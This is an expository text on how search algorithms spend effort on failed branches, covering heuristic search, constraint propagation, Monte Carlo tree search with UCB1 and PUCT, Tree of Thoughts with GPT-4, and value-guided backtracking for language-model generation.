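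In Gripper with 16 balls, the first rule expands 47 states, one for each step of the plan, because preferring a small *h* finishes the plan nearest to completion. The second rule prefers a large *h*, so it develops all the shortest plans together and, by Fukunaga's formula, expands 5,046,238 states. The heuristic is perfect in both cases, and the extra five million states are unnecessary.

Preferring a small *h* is not always best when steps have different costs. Fukunaga gives an example with two paths to the goal that have the same total cost. The first starts with a step that covers half the cost and then takes many small steps. The second starts with a small step and finishes with a single large one. If the total cost is 200, a search that prefers a small *h* follows the first path and needs 100 expansions after the start, while the second path would need only one. The search does this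 extra work without abandoning any branch.

Some problems have a simple greedy rule that guides search as well as a perfect heuristic would. To make change with the fewest coins from 25, 10, 5 and 1 cent pieces, a cashier can always take the largest coin that does not exceed the amount still owed. A small change to the problem can break such a rule. Without the 5 cent piece, the same rule makes 30 cents from a 25 and five 1s, although three 10s would do. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, observe that one can view a greedy algorithm as a heuristic search with an ideal rule for breaking ties.

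Another way to avoid failure in constraint problems is to remove dead ends before the search begins. Solving a constraint problem means choosing a value for each of several variables, subject to rules about which values can go together. Suppose three meetings A, B and C must take place in that order, each in one of four time slots. Putting A in slot 3 leads to a dead end, because B must then take slot 4, which leaves no slot for C.

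A program can prevent this by checking pairs of meetings in advance and deleting any slot for one meeting that conflicts with every slot for the other. C can't be in slot 1, because B must come before it, and B can't be in slot 4, because C must come after it. Repeating the check leaves slots 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B, and 3 and 4 for C. Whichever remaining slot the program picks for A, a suitable slot is available for B, and then for C, so it can schedule the meetings in order without backtracking.

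Eugene Freuder proved a general version of this in 1982. Suppose the variables are ordered so that each shares constraints with at most *w* earlier ones, and that any valid choice of values for up to *w* variables can be extended to any other variable. Then a search that assigns values in that order never has to backtrack. In the meetings example *w* is 1, so checking pairs is enough. When *w* is larger, the program must check larger groups of variables, and the work grows exponentially with group size.

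The advance checks are also a form of generate-and-test. The program tries B in slot 4, finds that this leaves no slot that works for C, and rejects slot 4 for B. It has still tried a value that fails, but in a small problem about two meetings instead of partway through a full schedule.

### What it costs to compute good guidance

For many problems, there is probably no fast way to compute near-perfect guidance. Helmert and Röger discuss planning competition domains in which finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for a great many others. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

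Helmert and Röger cite a proof that computing an almost perfect heuristic in polynomial time for one of these domains would mean P equals NP. A fixed error of *c* steps becomes a smaller percentage of the plan as plans get longer, so such a heuristic would make it possible to approximate the best cost as closely as anyone liked. For these domains, that can't be done in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

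This argument doesn't apply to Gripper, where finding a shortest plan is easy. For an even number of balls *k*, the shortest plan has 3*k* − 1 steps. A workshop paper in the *HDIP proceedings* describes merge-and-shrink, a method that builds a simplified model of a planning problem by combining its parts and grouping states. For some of the easy domains, it can compute a perfect heuristic in polynomial time. Gripper's five million states therefore result from using a slightly wrong heuristic where a perfect one can be computed in polynomial time.

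A similar argument shows that if P doesn't equal NP, any fast rule for choosing values in logical constraint problems must sometimes lead to a dead end, even when a solution exists. Deciding whether a set of logical constraints has any solution is NP-hard, even with no requirement to find the best one. If a fast rule always kept a solution possible when one existed, a program could use it to set each variable in turn and then check the result. That would decide every instance quickly, which would again mean that P equals NP.

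A common way to get a heuristic is to remove some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version, called a relaxed problem. In the Eight Puzzle, for example, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty square. If tiles could pass through each other, each would need only as many moves as its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance from its goal position. The total for all the tiles, called the Manhattan distance, is an admissible heuristic and takes almost no time to compute.

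A relaxed problem that keeps more of the constraints gives more accurate estimates, but solving it may require a search of its own. Hansson and colleagues proved that this secondary search doesn't reduce the total work. They compared a direct search, which applies a simple heuristic to the original problem, with a layered search, which uses that heuristic to search a relaxed problem at each state and then uses the results as a better heuristic for the original. The layered search must expand every state that the direct search is forced to expand, either in the original problem or while computing the heuristic.

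The proof considers a state that the better heuristic seems to spare the main search from visiting. If the main search never reaches that state, the heuristic must have given a high estimate at some earlier state on the way to it. To compute that estimate, the secondary search had to go beyond the state that the main search avoided. The wasted effort has moved from the main search to the secondary one, as it did with the short look-ahead in the previous section.

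Some exceptions to the theorem matter in practice. The theorem covers heuristics that come from deleting constraints, but it doesn't apply if the relaxed problem splits into independent parts, because searching several small problems can be far quicker than searching one large one. Even then, the search may not be faster. Hansson and colleagues describe an Eight Puzzle heuristic that partly accounts for the empty square and splits into one problem about rows and another about columns. It is more accurate than Manhattan distance, but computing it made the overall search about six times slower. In a different puzzle, a heuristic obtained by splitting the problem did save time.

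The theorem is also about the computation needed to solve a single problem. A designer can spread the work of computing guidance over many searches by doing it once and reusing the result, as with a value function learned from many earlier games. Later searches may then contain few failed branches because the earlier ones explored so many.

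## Why does Monte Carlo tree search keep trying moves that look bad?

Monte Carlo tree search estimates a move's value from the average result of trial continuations, and an average over a few trials can be badly wrong. A search that dropped every move with poor early results would sometimes drop the best one. Monte Carlo tree search therefore occasionally retries moves that look weak, and most of those trials only confirm that the move is weak.

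Monte Carlo tree search revises its estimates as it searches, whereas the heuristics in the previous sections gave each state a fixed estimate. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006 in work on the board game Go. Programs now use it for many games, and researchers have applied it to the reasoning steps of language models.

### The four phases of a simulation

The search builds a tree from the current position by running many simulations, each with four phases.

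1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search picks a move at each position by a rule that weighs past results against the number of trials, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree there.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who is winning in that position. Early programs played quick, partly random moves to the end of the game and recorded the result. Later ones ask a neural network.
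4. **Backing up.** It adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count. A win for one player is a loss for the other, so the result is reversed at alternate levels.

When the simulations run out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. A high average over three visits may be luck, but a move with hundreds of visits has kept a good average through many trials.

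### UCB1 with three moves

The usual selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The rule is called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed it. It gives each option *i* the score

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

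and picks the option with the highest score. The first term is the option's average result so far, between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. In the second term, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of trials the option has had and *t* is the number of trials all the options have had together. This term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the search tries the option, and grows slowly while the search tries the others.

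The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the average of *n* independent results falls short of the true rate by more than *x* is at most e<sup>−2*nx*²</sup>. Substituting the bonus for *x* gives *t*<sup>−4</sup>, so the true rate seldom exceeds the score. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, an algorithm that uses UCB1 at every position in a tree.

Suppose a position offers moves A, B and C. The search tries each once, and A and B win while C loses. It then tries A (which wins), B (which loses) and A again (which loses). UCB1 now gives these scores:

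| Move | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

C has the worst record but the highest score, so the search tries it next. Suppose C wins, which ties it with B, and the search then tries B. B loses, the search tries C again, and C wins. After nine trials in total, C has won two of its three, the same as A. If C had lost its second trial, its score would have dropped to 1.39 and the search would have gone back to B.

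### How many trials a worse option needs

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a gambler who does well on every bandit problem can't avoid trying the worse machines. "Doing well" here means that, whatever the payout rates are, the number of trials spent on worse machines grows more slowly than any power of the total, *T*. Suppose a worse machine pays out with probability *p* and the best with probability *q*. For large *T*, the expected number of trials of the worse machine is then at least about

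$$\frac{\ln T}{\text{KL}(p,q)}, \qquad \text{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence an average trial gives that the rate is *p* and not *q*. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6,

$$\text{KL}(0.5,\,0.6) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

With *T* = 10,000, ln *T* is about 9.21, so roughly 450 of the 10,000 trials go to the worse machine.

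The gambler has to keep testing the machine that looks worse because its poor record may be bad luck. A machine whose true rate was slightly above 0.6 could still pay out only half the time over *n* trials, with a probability of about e<sup>−*n*·KL</sup>. A gambler who then gave up on it would miss the better machine for almost all of the remaining trials. The expected loss, about *T* × e<sup>−*n*·KL</sup>, stays small only if *n* reaches about ln *T* / KL. After 450 trials, the chance of such a misleading record is about 1 in 10,000.

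A gambler who always plays the same machine wastes every trial unless that machine happens to be the best. The condition that a policy must do well on every problem excludes this one, much as the thesis in the first section excludes lucky guesses.

The bound is asymptotic: it describes what happens as *T* grows without limit, so 450 is a guide to the scale and not a strict minimum for 10,000 trials. UCB1 spends more. If each machine's average matched its true rate, the two scores would balance once the worse machine had had about 880 trials. The proven guarantee for UCB1 is much looser. As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, states it, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine is at most

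$$\frac{8K}{\Delta}\ln n + 5K$$

after *n* trials, with *K* machines and a gap of Δ between the best two. In this example that comes to about 1,480 lost payouts, but playing the worse machine every time would lose only 1,000.

This argument differs from the one about dead ends because the Lai–Robbins bound depends on noise. If each machine always paid the same amount, one trial of each would show which pays most. A dead end in the Game of 24 involves no noise, but the search still has to look further to recognise it. A chess position also has a fixed result under perfect play, so any noise comes from how the search evaluates positions.

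### PUCT and moves with a low prior

UCB1 has to try every option once before it can compare them. A Go player can have more than 300 legal moves, and trying them all at every position would use up most of the search. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced after it had beaten an earlier champion-defeating version by 100 games to 0, uses a neural network to decide where to look first. For each position, the network outputs a value (its estimate of who will win) and a prior, which is a probability for each move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule, a variant of one called PUCT. At position *s*, the search picks the move *a* with the highest

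$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*Q* is the move's average value, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is its prior, *N* is its visit count, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves at that position. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. Early on, the search tends to pick moves with a high prior and few visits. As the visits add up, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on *Q*. AlphaZero, the successor program that also plays chess and shogi, uses the same search.

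If the prior for a good move is close to zero, the search may never try it. Suppose *c*<sub>puct</sub> is 2, the favourite move has an average value of 0.2, and an untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. The search can't pick the untried move until 2*P*√*N* exceeds 0.2, where *N* is now the total number of visits at the position. That takes at least 10,000 simulations for a prior of 0.001, and at least a million for 0.0001. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training. An untried move becomes attractive if the averages of all the others fall below 0, but the search can miss a better move as long as the favourite still looks good.

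Training can make the omission permanent. The network learns to predict the search's visit counts, so a move that gets no visits gets an even lower prior next time. Silver and colleagues therefore added noise to the prior at the root during self-play:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a.$$

Here *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the network's own probability, and the *η*<sub>*a*</sub> are random numbers that sum to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the weight on a few moves. If a move with almost no prior gets a noise value of 0.2, its prior rises to 0.05, and in the example above the search would try it within a few dozen simulations. Most moves the noise promotes are bad, and the search soon stops visiting them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) sets the parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for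 shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the usual number of legal moves.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found a similar obstacle when they used reinforcement learning to improve a chess network that plays without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains came from puzzles where the network had already ranked the winning move second or third. Training recovered no solution that started with a probability below about 0.05. They explain that this kind of training learns only from moves the network plays, so it can't recover a move whose probability has reached zero.

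### Playing with and without search

Silver and colleagues also measured how much AlphaGo Zero depends on its search. They had the network play its highest-probability move with no look-ahead and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The full program, using search with five seconds a move, reached 5,185.

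Later chess tests show the same pattern as those older figures. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a network trained on limited hardware.

| Network | Without search | With search | Search per move |
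|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Limited-hardware network (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings are on the same scale. In the last row, the final tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, added only 137 points.

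Networks that play without search have become much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters on 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The network chooses a move by scoring each legal move once. It reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which they call grandmaster level, but 2,299 in their tournament against other programs. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, anchored their ratings to that 2,299 and got 2,347 from a network that evaluates each position once. Their network used about a thirtieth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' network did.

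Miłosz and colleagues think "grandmaster" overstates the evidence and prefer "master". Online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the only reported match against a person outside online blitz, a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100.

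The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on yet another scale. Better networks have also helped these programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network design added over 100 points to Leela's rating with search, and that Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

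Much of the searchless networks' skill also comes from earlier searches. Leela's network learned from the visit counts of its own tree search, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's evaluations. A network may also look ahead to some extent in its activations, so it could still compare moves internally when it plays in a single pass.

### When early results mislead the search

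UCT can take an extremely long time to find the best move if the path to it looks worse at every step. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example with *D* choices in a row, where the search can stop or continue at each one. With *D* = 20, stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1. A chess sacrifice is somewhat similar, since the player loses a piece immediately and benefits only several moves later.

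Every early trial that continues ends in less than 0.95, so the average for continuing is poor and the search spends nearly all its time on stopping. The same thing happens at each later choice. Coquelin and Munos find that UCT wastes only a logarithmic number of trials in the long run, but this may hold only after an enormous number of trials.

Their proof contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected. They also extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, for the case where the network gives both moves equal priors. If *m*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of visits to the position after *d* continuing moves, then by the time the search first reaches the best ending,

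$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2,$$

where *c* is *c*<sub>puct</sub> times the prior. Once the counts are large enough, each level closer to the root needs roughly the square of the visits below it. With *D* = 20 and *c* = 2, the formula they derive gives at least 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or more than 10<sup>77</sup>. (The paper prints 2<sup>2048</sup> for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The whole tree has only about a million paths, so an exhaustive search would finish quickly.

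The example is a worst case. Orseau and Munos point out that the bound doesn't apply to a program that never revisits a finished path, because such a program soon runs out of places to stop. The search would also get through much sooner if the network gave continuing a high prior.

Coquelin and Munos propose a more cautious version of UCT, with much larger bonuses near the root, where an average takes longest to become reliable. Its scores are true upper bounds with high probability, so the search can't overlook a good branch for as long. But it tries both moves at the root almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with *D*, even if everything below one move has a reward of 1 and everything below the other has a reward of 0.

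## What changes when a language model proposes and judges the branches?

When a language model is both the generator and the tester, it may propose branches that don't lead to a solution, reject a branch that does, or accept a wrong answer. Backtracking makes up for many errors in judging unfinished branches, but generating more candidates does little to help when the tester accepts wrong final answers.

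### Tree of Thoughts

In Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), an ordinary program stores the search tree and calls GPT-4 to propose steps and to judge the states they lead to. Each step is a "thought", a piece of text whose size depends on the task, such as one equation in the Game of 24 or one word in a crossword. A thought has to be short enough for the model to propose several different ones, and long enough for it to judge whether the step helps, which a single token usually isn't.

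For the Game of 24 the program searches breadth-first, which means that it develops several states side by side, one level at a time:

1. It gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations.
2. It asks the model whether each resulting state can reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the permitted verdicts. It asks three times and combines the answers.
3. It keeps the five best states and discards the rest.
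4. After three rounds, it has the model write out the complete expression.

The model judges a branch by trying a few continuations and roughly estimating size. It can confirm 5, 5 and 14 by adding them up, and dismiss 1, 2 and 3 as too small.

The test set was 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
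| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Revising a wrong answer up to ten times | 27% |
| Any of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per level | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains of thought had already failed after their first equation. A hundred independent chains per puzzle solve many more puzzles (49%), but only if a perfect tester picks out the correct chain. Tree of Thoughts solved still more and generated fewer tokens per puzzle (about 5,500 against 6,700), although it cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

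Yao and colleagues also split proposing and judging between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 judging, the search solved 64% of the puzzles. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%, and with GPT-3.5 in both roles, it solved 19%. On this game, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the judgments.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A later paper on model-guided search, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), reports 81% on the Game of 24 with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same comparison.

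### A mistaken "impossible"

The second test used five-by-five crosswords with ten clues. Here the program searches depth-first, filling in the most promising word and then asking the model whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer. As soon as the model judges any clue impossible, the program prunes the branch, abandoning everything below that point, and backtracks. After at most 100 steps, it returns the fullest grid it has found.

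Yao and colleagues ran the search on 20 puzzles, then removed parts of it to see what each contributed:

| Version | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |
| Full search, best grid picked with hindsight | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |

Pruning helped on the whole, but some of the model's verdicts were wrong. The puzzles contain rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". It sometimes judged a word impossible when the grid was correct. Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which the search with pruning could not solve within 100 steps. The unpruned search returned only one of those four solutions, because its rule for choosing the final grid did not select the others.

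If the model wrongly labels a branch "maybe", the search wastes some steps in a dead end, but if it wrongly labels one "impossible", the search may lose the only route to the solution and never return to it. A* avoids this loss when its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal, but a language model's verdict has no such guarantee.

### From an outside program to a single trace

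In Tree of Thoughts, the outside program decides when to backtrack. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models search within one reasoning trace, so the model also decides when to give up on a branch.

DeepSeek had also tried training with tree search, and its 2025 paper on R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers had a model search for answers guided by a value model, trained both models on the results, and repeated the process. Text offers far more continuations than a chess position, so they capped the number at each node, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide each step. They concluded that tree search could still help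 a trained model when answering questions, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained a major challenge.

Tree search in training has worked better in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero's way of learning from its own searches.

### What an exact process verifier saves

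A process verifier is a model or function that scores an unfinished answer. Its possible benefit is easiest to see when it makes no mistakes. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a verifier that determines whether an unfinished text has at least one continuation that would satisfy the task. They measure effort by the number of calls to the language model, each of which produces one token.

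Suppose the task is to produce a string of 20 zeros, and the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. A search that tests only finished strings succeeds on average once in 2<sup>20</sup> attempts. Each attempt takes 20 model calls, so the search needs about 21 million calls on average. A search that runs the verifier after every token, and redraws the token if the verifier rejects it, needs an average of two model calls per position, or 40 in all.

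Half of the 40 tokens the model proposes are still wrong, but the verifier ends each failed branch after a single token.

Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are intractable without such a verifier. In one construction, the model's behaviour depends on a secret string of *D* − 1 digits, and a query reveals something about the secret only if it matches exactly. They state that any method needs at least 2<sup>*D*−1</sup> calls on average. Trying the possibilities in random order takes about half that many, but the number still grows exponentially with *D*. In a second construction, producing a valid string means solving the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a set that add up to a given total.

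An exact verifier for such a task would let the search avoid every dead end, but computing its output would also be NP-hard. In practice, developers train verifiers on examples, and these make mistakes.

Botta and colleagues therefore have their algorithm erase the last few tokens when a trained verifier rejects the text so far. The algorithm replaces them with the model's most probable token at each position, then continues generating. It can do this up to a fixed number of times. Removing several tokens helps because the error may have occurred before the point at which the verifier rejected the text. Choosing the most probable tokens returns the model to the kind of text it handles well. They report that erasing improved accuracy, variety and efficiency over the usual methods when the model wrote test cases for Python functions.

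The designer still has to choose how many tokens to erase and how often. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) derives a backtracking rule from the verifier's scores.

### How small errors add up

The verifier in their analysis is a value function. For a pass-or-fail task, the true value of an unfinished answer *s* is the chance that the language model, continuing from *s* in its usual way, would produce an answer that passes:

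$$V^\star(s) = \Pr(\text{the finished answer passes} \mid \text{it begins with } s).$$

With the exact value function, a model can write a correct answer straight through. At each position it chooses the next token *t* with probability proportional to

$$\pi(t \mid s) \times V^\star(s\,t),$$

where *π* is the model's usual probability for the token and *s t* is the text with that token added. Tokens that lead to a dead end have a value of zero, so the model never picks them. The finished answers also appear in the right proportions, meaning the proportions they would have if the model wrote many complete answers and discarded every failure. The proportions matter when someone wants varied answers, such as a range of different test cases for a program.

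A trained value function *V̂* only approximates *V*\*. Rohatgi and colleagues suppose that its estimates are never off by more than a factor of 1 + *ε*:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{\hat V(s)}{V^\star(s)} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

The first example uses the letters a, b and c. The model picks each letter with equal probability, and a string of length *H* passes if it contains no c. Each letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c, so after *h* letters without a c, the true value is (2/3)<sup>*H*−*h*</sup>. Once a c appears, the true value is zero.

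Now suppose the value function is exact, except that it overrates every passing string that ends in a by the factor 1 + *ε*. A model that writes straight through should choose a and b equally often. Instead it chooses a with probability

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon},$$

or about 52.4% when *ε* is 0.1.

Because the same small bias recurs at every position, the expected number of extra a's is about *εH*/4, which grows in proportion to the length. The standard deviation of the number of a's is √*H*/2, which grows only with the square root of the length. The ratio of the two, about *ε*√*H*/2, measures how far the output has drifted from the right distribution.

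With *ε* = 0.1 and 100 letters, the model writes about 52 a's on average when it should write 50. The standard deviation is 5, so the difference is hard to see in a single string. With 10,000 letters, it averages about 5,238 when it should average 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50. Fewer than one in a hundred strings of that length should have more than 5,119 a's, but about 99% of this model's strings do.

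No string in this example contains a c, so every answer passes and the model never enters a dead end. The only error is in the proportions of the answers. The example gives no reason to backtrack if someone wants only one correct answer.

A value function that detects mistakes too late can prevent the search from finding any correct answer. In another task, each answer consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five binary digits. The last digit of each block is a check digit, which shows whether the digits before it contain an odd or even number of 1s, and an answer passes if every check digit is 0. The check digit is determined once the digit before it is written, but value functions are slow to learn the odd-or-even pattern. They soon learn to recognise a wrong check digit, but that is one step too late to prevent it. A model writing straight through then has about a 50% chance of getting each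 block right, and gets all ten blocks right about once in 1,024 attempts, as the *p*<sup>*d*</sup> formula gives for *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 10.

### The VGB walk, step by step

Rohatgi and colleagues call their remedy VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989. The walk moves about the tree of unfinished answers, starting from the empty answer. At an unfinished answer *s*, it does the following:

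1. With probability 1/2 it stays where it is, a technical device that the proof needs.
2. Otherwise it gives the option of erasing the last token a weight of *V̂*(*s*). The empty answer has nothing to erase.
3. It gives each possible next token *t* a weight of *π*(*t* | *s*) × *V̂*(*s t*), exactly as in writing straight through.
4. It picks one of these options with probability proportional to its weight, and makes that move.

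At a finished answer, the walk can only stay or erase. It stops after a set number of steps and outputs its last position if that is a finished answer. Otherwise, it starts again.

Erasing corrects the bias because each estimate affects both how often the walk enters a string and how often it leaves. If the value function overrates a string, the walk enters it too often, but the inflated value also increases the weight for erasing the last letter, so the walk leaves too readily. In the three-letter example with *ε* = 0.1, when the walk moves from a string, it goes back 51.2% of the time if the string ends in *a* and 48.8% of the time if it ends in *b*.

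Over a long walk, these effects cancel exactly. The walk crosses the link between *s* and *s t* equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(s\,t) \times \hat V(s\,t),$$

where *π*(*s t*) is the model's usual probability of writing the whole text *s t*. A finished answer has only one link, the one that leads back. The walk therefore visits it in proportion to its usual probability times its own score. If the test of finished answers is exact, errors in the scores of unfinished answers have no effect on these proportions.

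The main theorem puts a limit on how long this takes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a run needs about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

steps for an answer of *H* tokens. Even if every estimate may be off by a factor of two, so that *ε* = 1, the second factor is only 16.

The *H*<sup>2</sup> comes from how often the walk turns back. When the value function is exact, the weights of all the next tokens add up to the weight for erasing, so the walk goes back about as often as it goes forward. Like any random walk with equal chances of stepping either way, it needs about *H*<sup>2</sup> moves to get *H* steps from where it started. A model writing straight through with the same exact values would need only *H* moves. VGB's backtracking protects against errors in the value function, but it adds moves even when there are no errors.

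A run also usually ends on an unfinished answer. The theorem guarantees a finished one with probability at least 1/(8(1 + *ε*)*H*), which is 1 in 880 for *H* = 100 and *ε* = 0.1. With restarts, the total work grows roughly as *H*<sup>3</sup>. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at finished answers would reduce this to *H*<sup>2</sup>, which may be the limit for algorithms of this type.

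### What the theorem leaves open

The comparison covers only one method without backtracking, writing straight through with the value function as a guide, so it doesn't establish that every such method must fail. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether methods that develop many unfinished answers in parallel and copy the promising ones could match VGB's guarantee.

They do show that one popular alternative, beam search, can fail even with exact values. At each step, beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring unfinished answers. In their example, which uses partial credit, an answer has 20 binary digits. An answer that starts with 1 always scores 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise scores nothing.

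Answers that start with 0 have an average score of 1/1,024, so a beam search that keeps 512 or fewer candidates discards all of them and ends with a score of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the score finds a perfect answer a third of the time. With a pass-or-fail test and exact values, beam search can't discard every correct answer this way, because any branch with a value above zero still contains one.

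The strongest form of the theorem requires an exact test of finished answers, which is realistic for arithmetic or for code with a complete set of tests, but not for an essay. Without such a test, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, which also requires the errors in the estimates to be limited only on average, not in every case. The number of steps can grow as *H*<sup>5</sup>, and the result guarantees only that VGB keeps most of the right answers from becoming too rare. With *H* = 100, *ε* = 0.1 and an allowance of 10% for exceptions, "too rare" means more than about 58,000 times less likely than they should be.

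The assumptions of both theorems also rule out the crossword mistake. If the value function gives a score of zero to an unfinished answer that could still succeed, the ratio of the true value to the estimate is infinite, so no *ε* is large enough to cover it. VGB can recover from a positive estimate that is too low, but its walk never enters a branch scored zero, because the weight for entering it is zero.

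A value function doesn't need backtracking if it is consistent, meaning that the score of every unfinished answer equals the average score one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. The value function in the three-letter example is inconsistent because when it gives a string ending in b a score of *v*, the average score one letter later is (1 + *ε*/2)*v*.

A consistent value function is the exact value function for a slightly different task. A model that uses it to write without backtracking samples perfectly for that task, and its distance from the right distribution for the original task doesn't grow with length. One way to get consistency is to train a second language model and derive the scores from how its probabilities differ from the original model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency explains why such scores have worked better in practice as a token-by-token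 guide, though they may be harder to learn.

### Accuracy, variety and computing cost

The most detailed experiment uses balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which most brackets were square. They then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it handled badly, and trained a value function on 10,000 of its attempts to finish the string. Each method wrote 3,000 completions of 17 tokens, with no exact final test to correct them:

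| Method | Steps per answer | Valid answers | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Writing straight through with the value function | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

VGB cut the failures from 42% to about 7% but took 23 times as many steps. This version stops at the first finished answer, which avoids restarts but may bias the results. Even with an exact value function, it would need 17<sup>2</sup> = 289 steps on average, so most of the steps come from the design of the walk rather than from errors in this value function.

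The version with momentum tends to keep moving in the same direction and needs a fifth of the steps. But in a separate test of how well the proportions matched, it did no better than writing straight through.

If one valid answer is enough, the method in the last row of the table is the best choice. For each position, it draws eight candidate tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest. It never erases a token it has kept, so its failed candidates are one token long. It produces less variety, though, finding only 18 different valid answers where VGB found 137.

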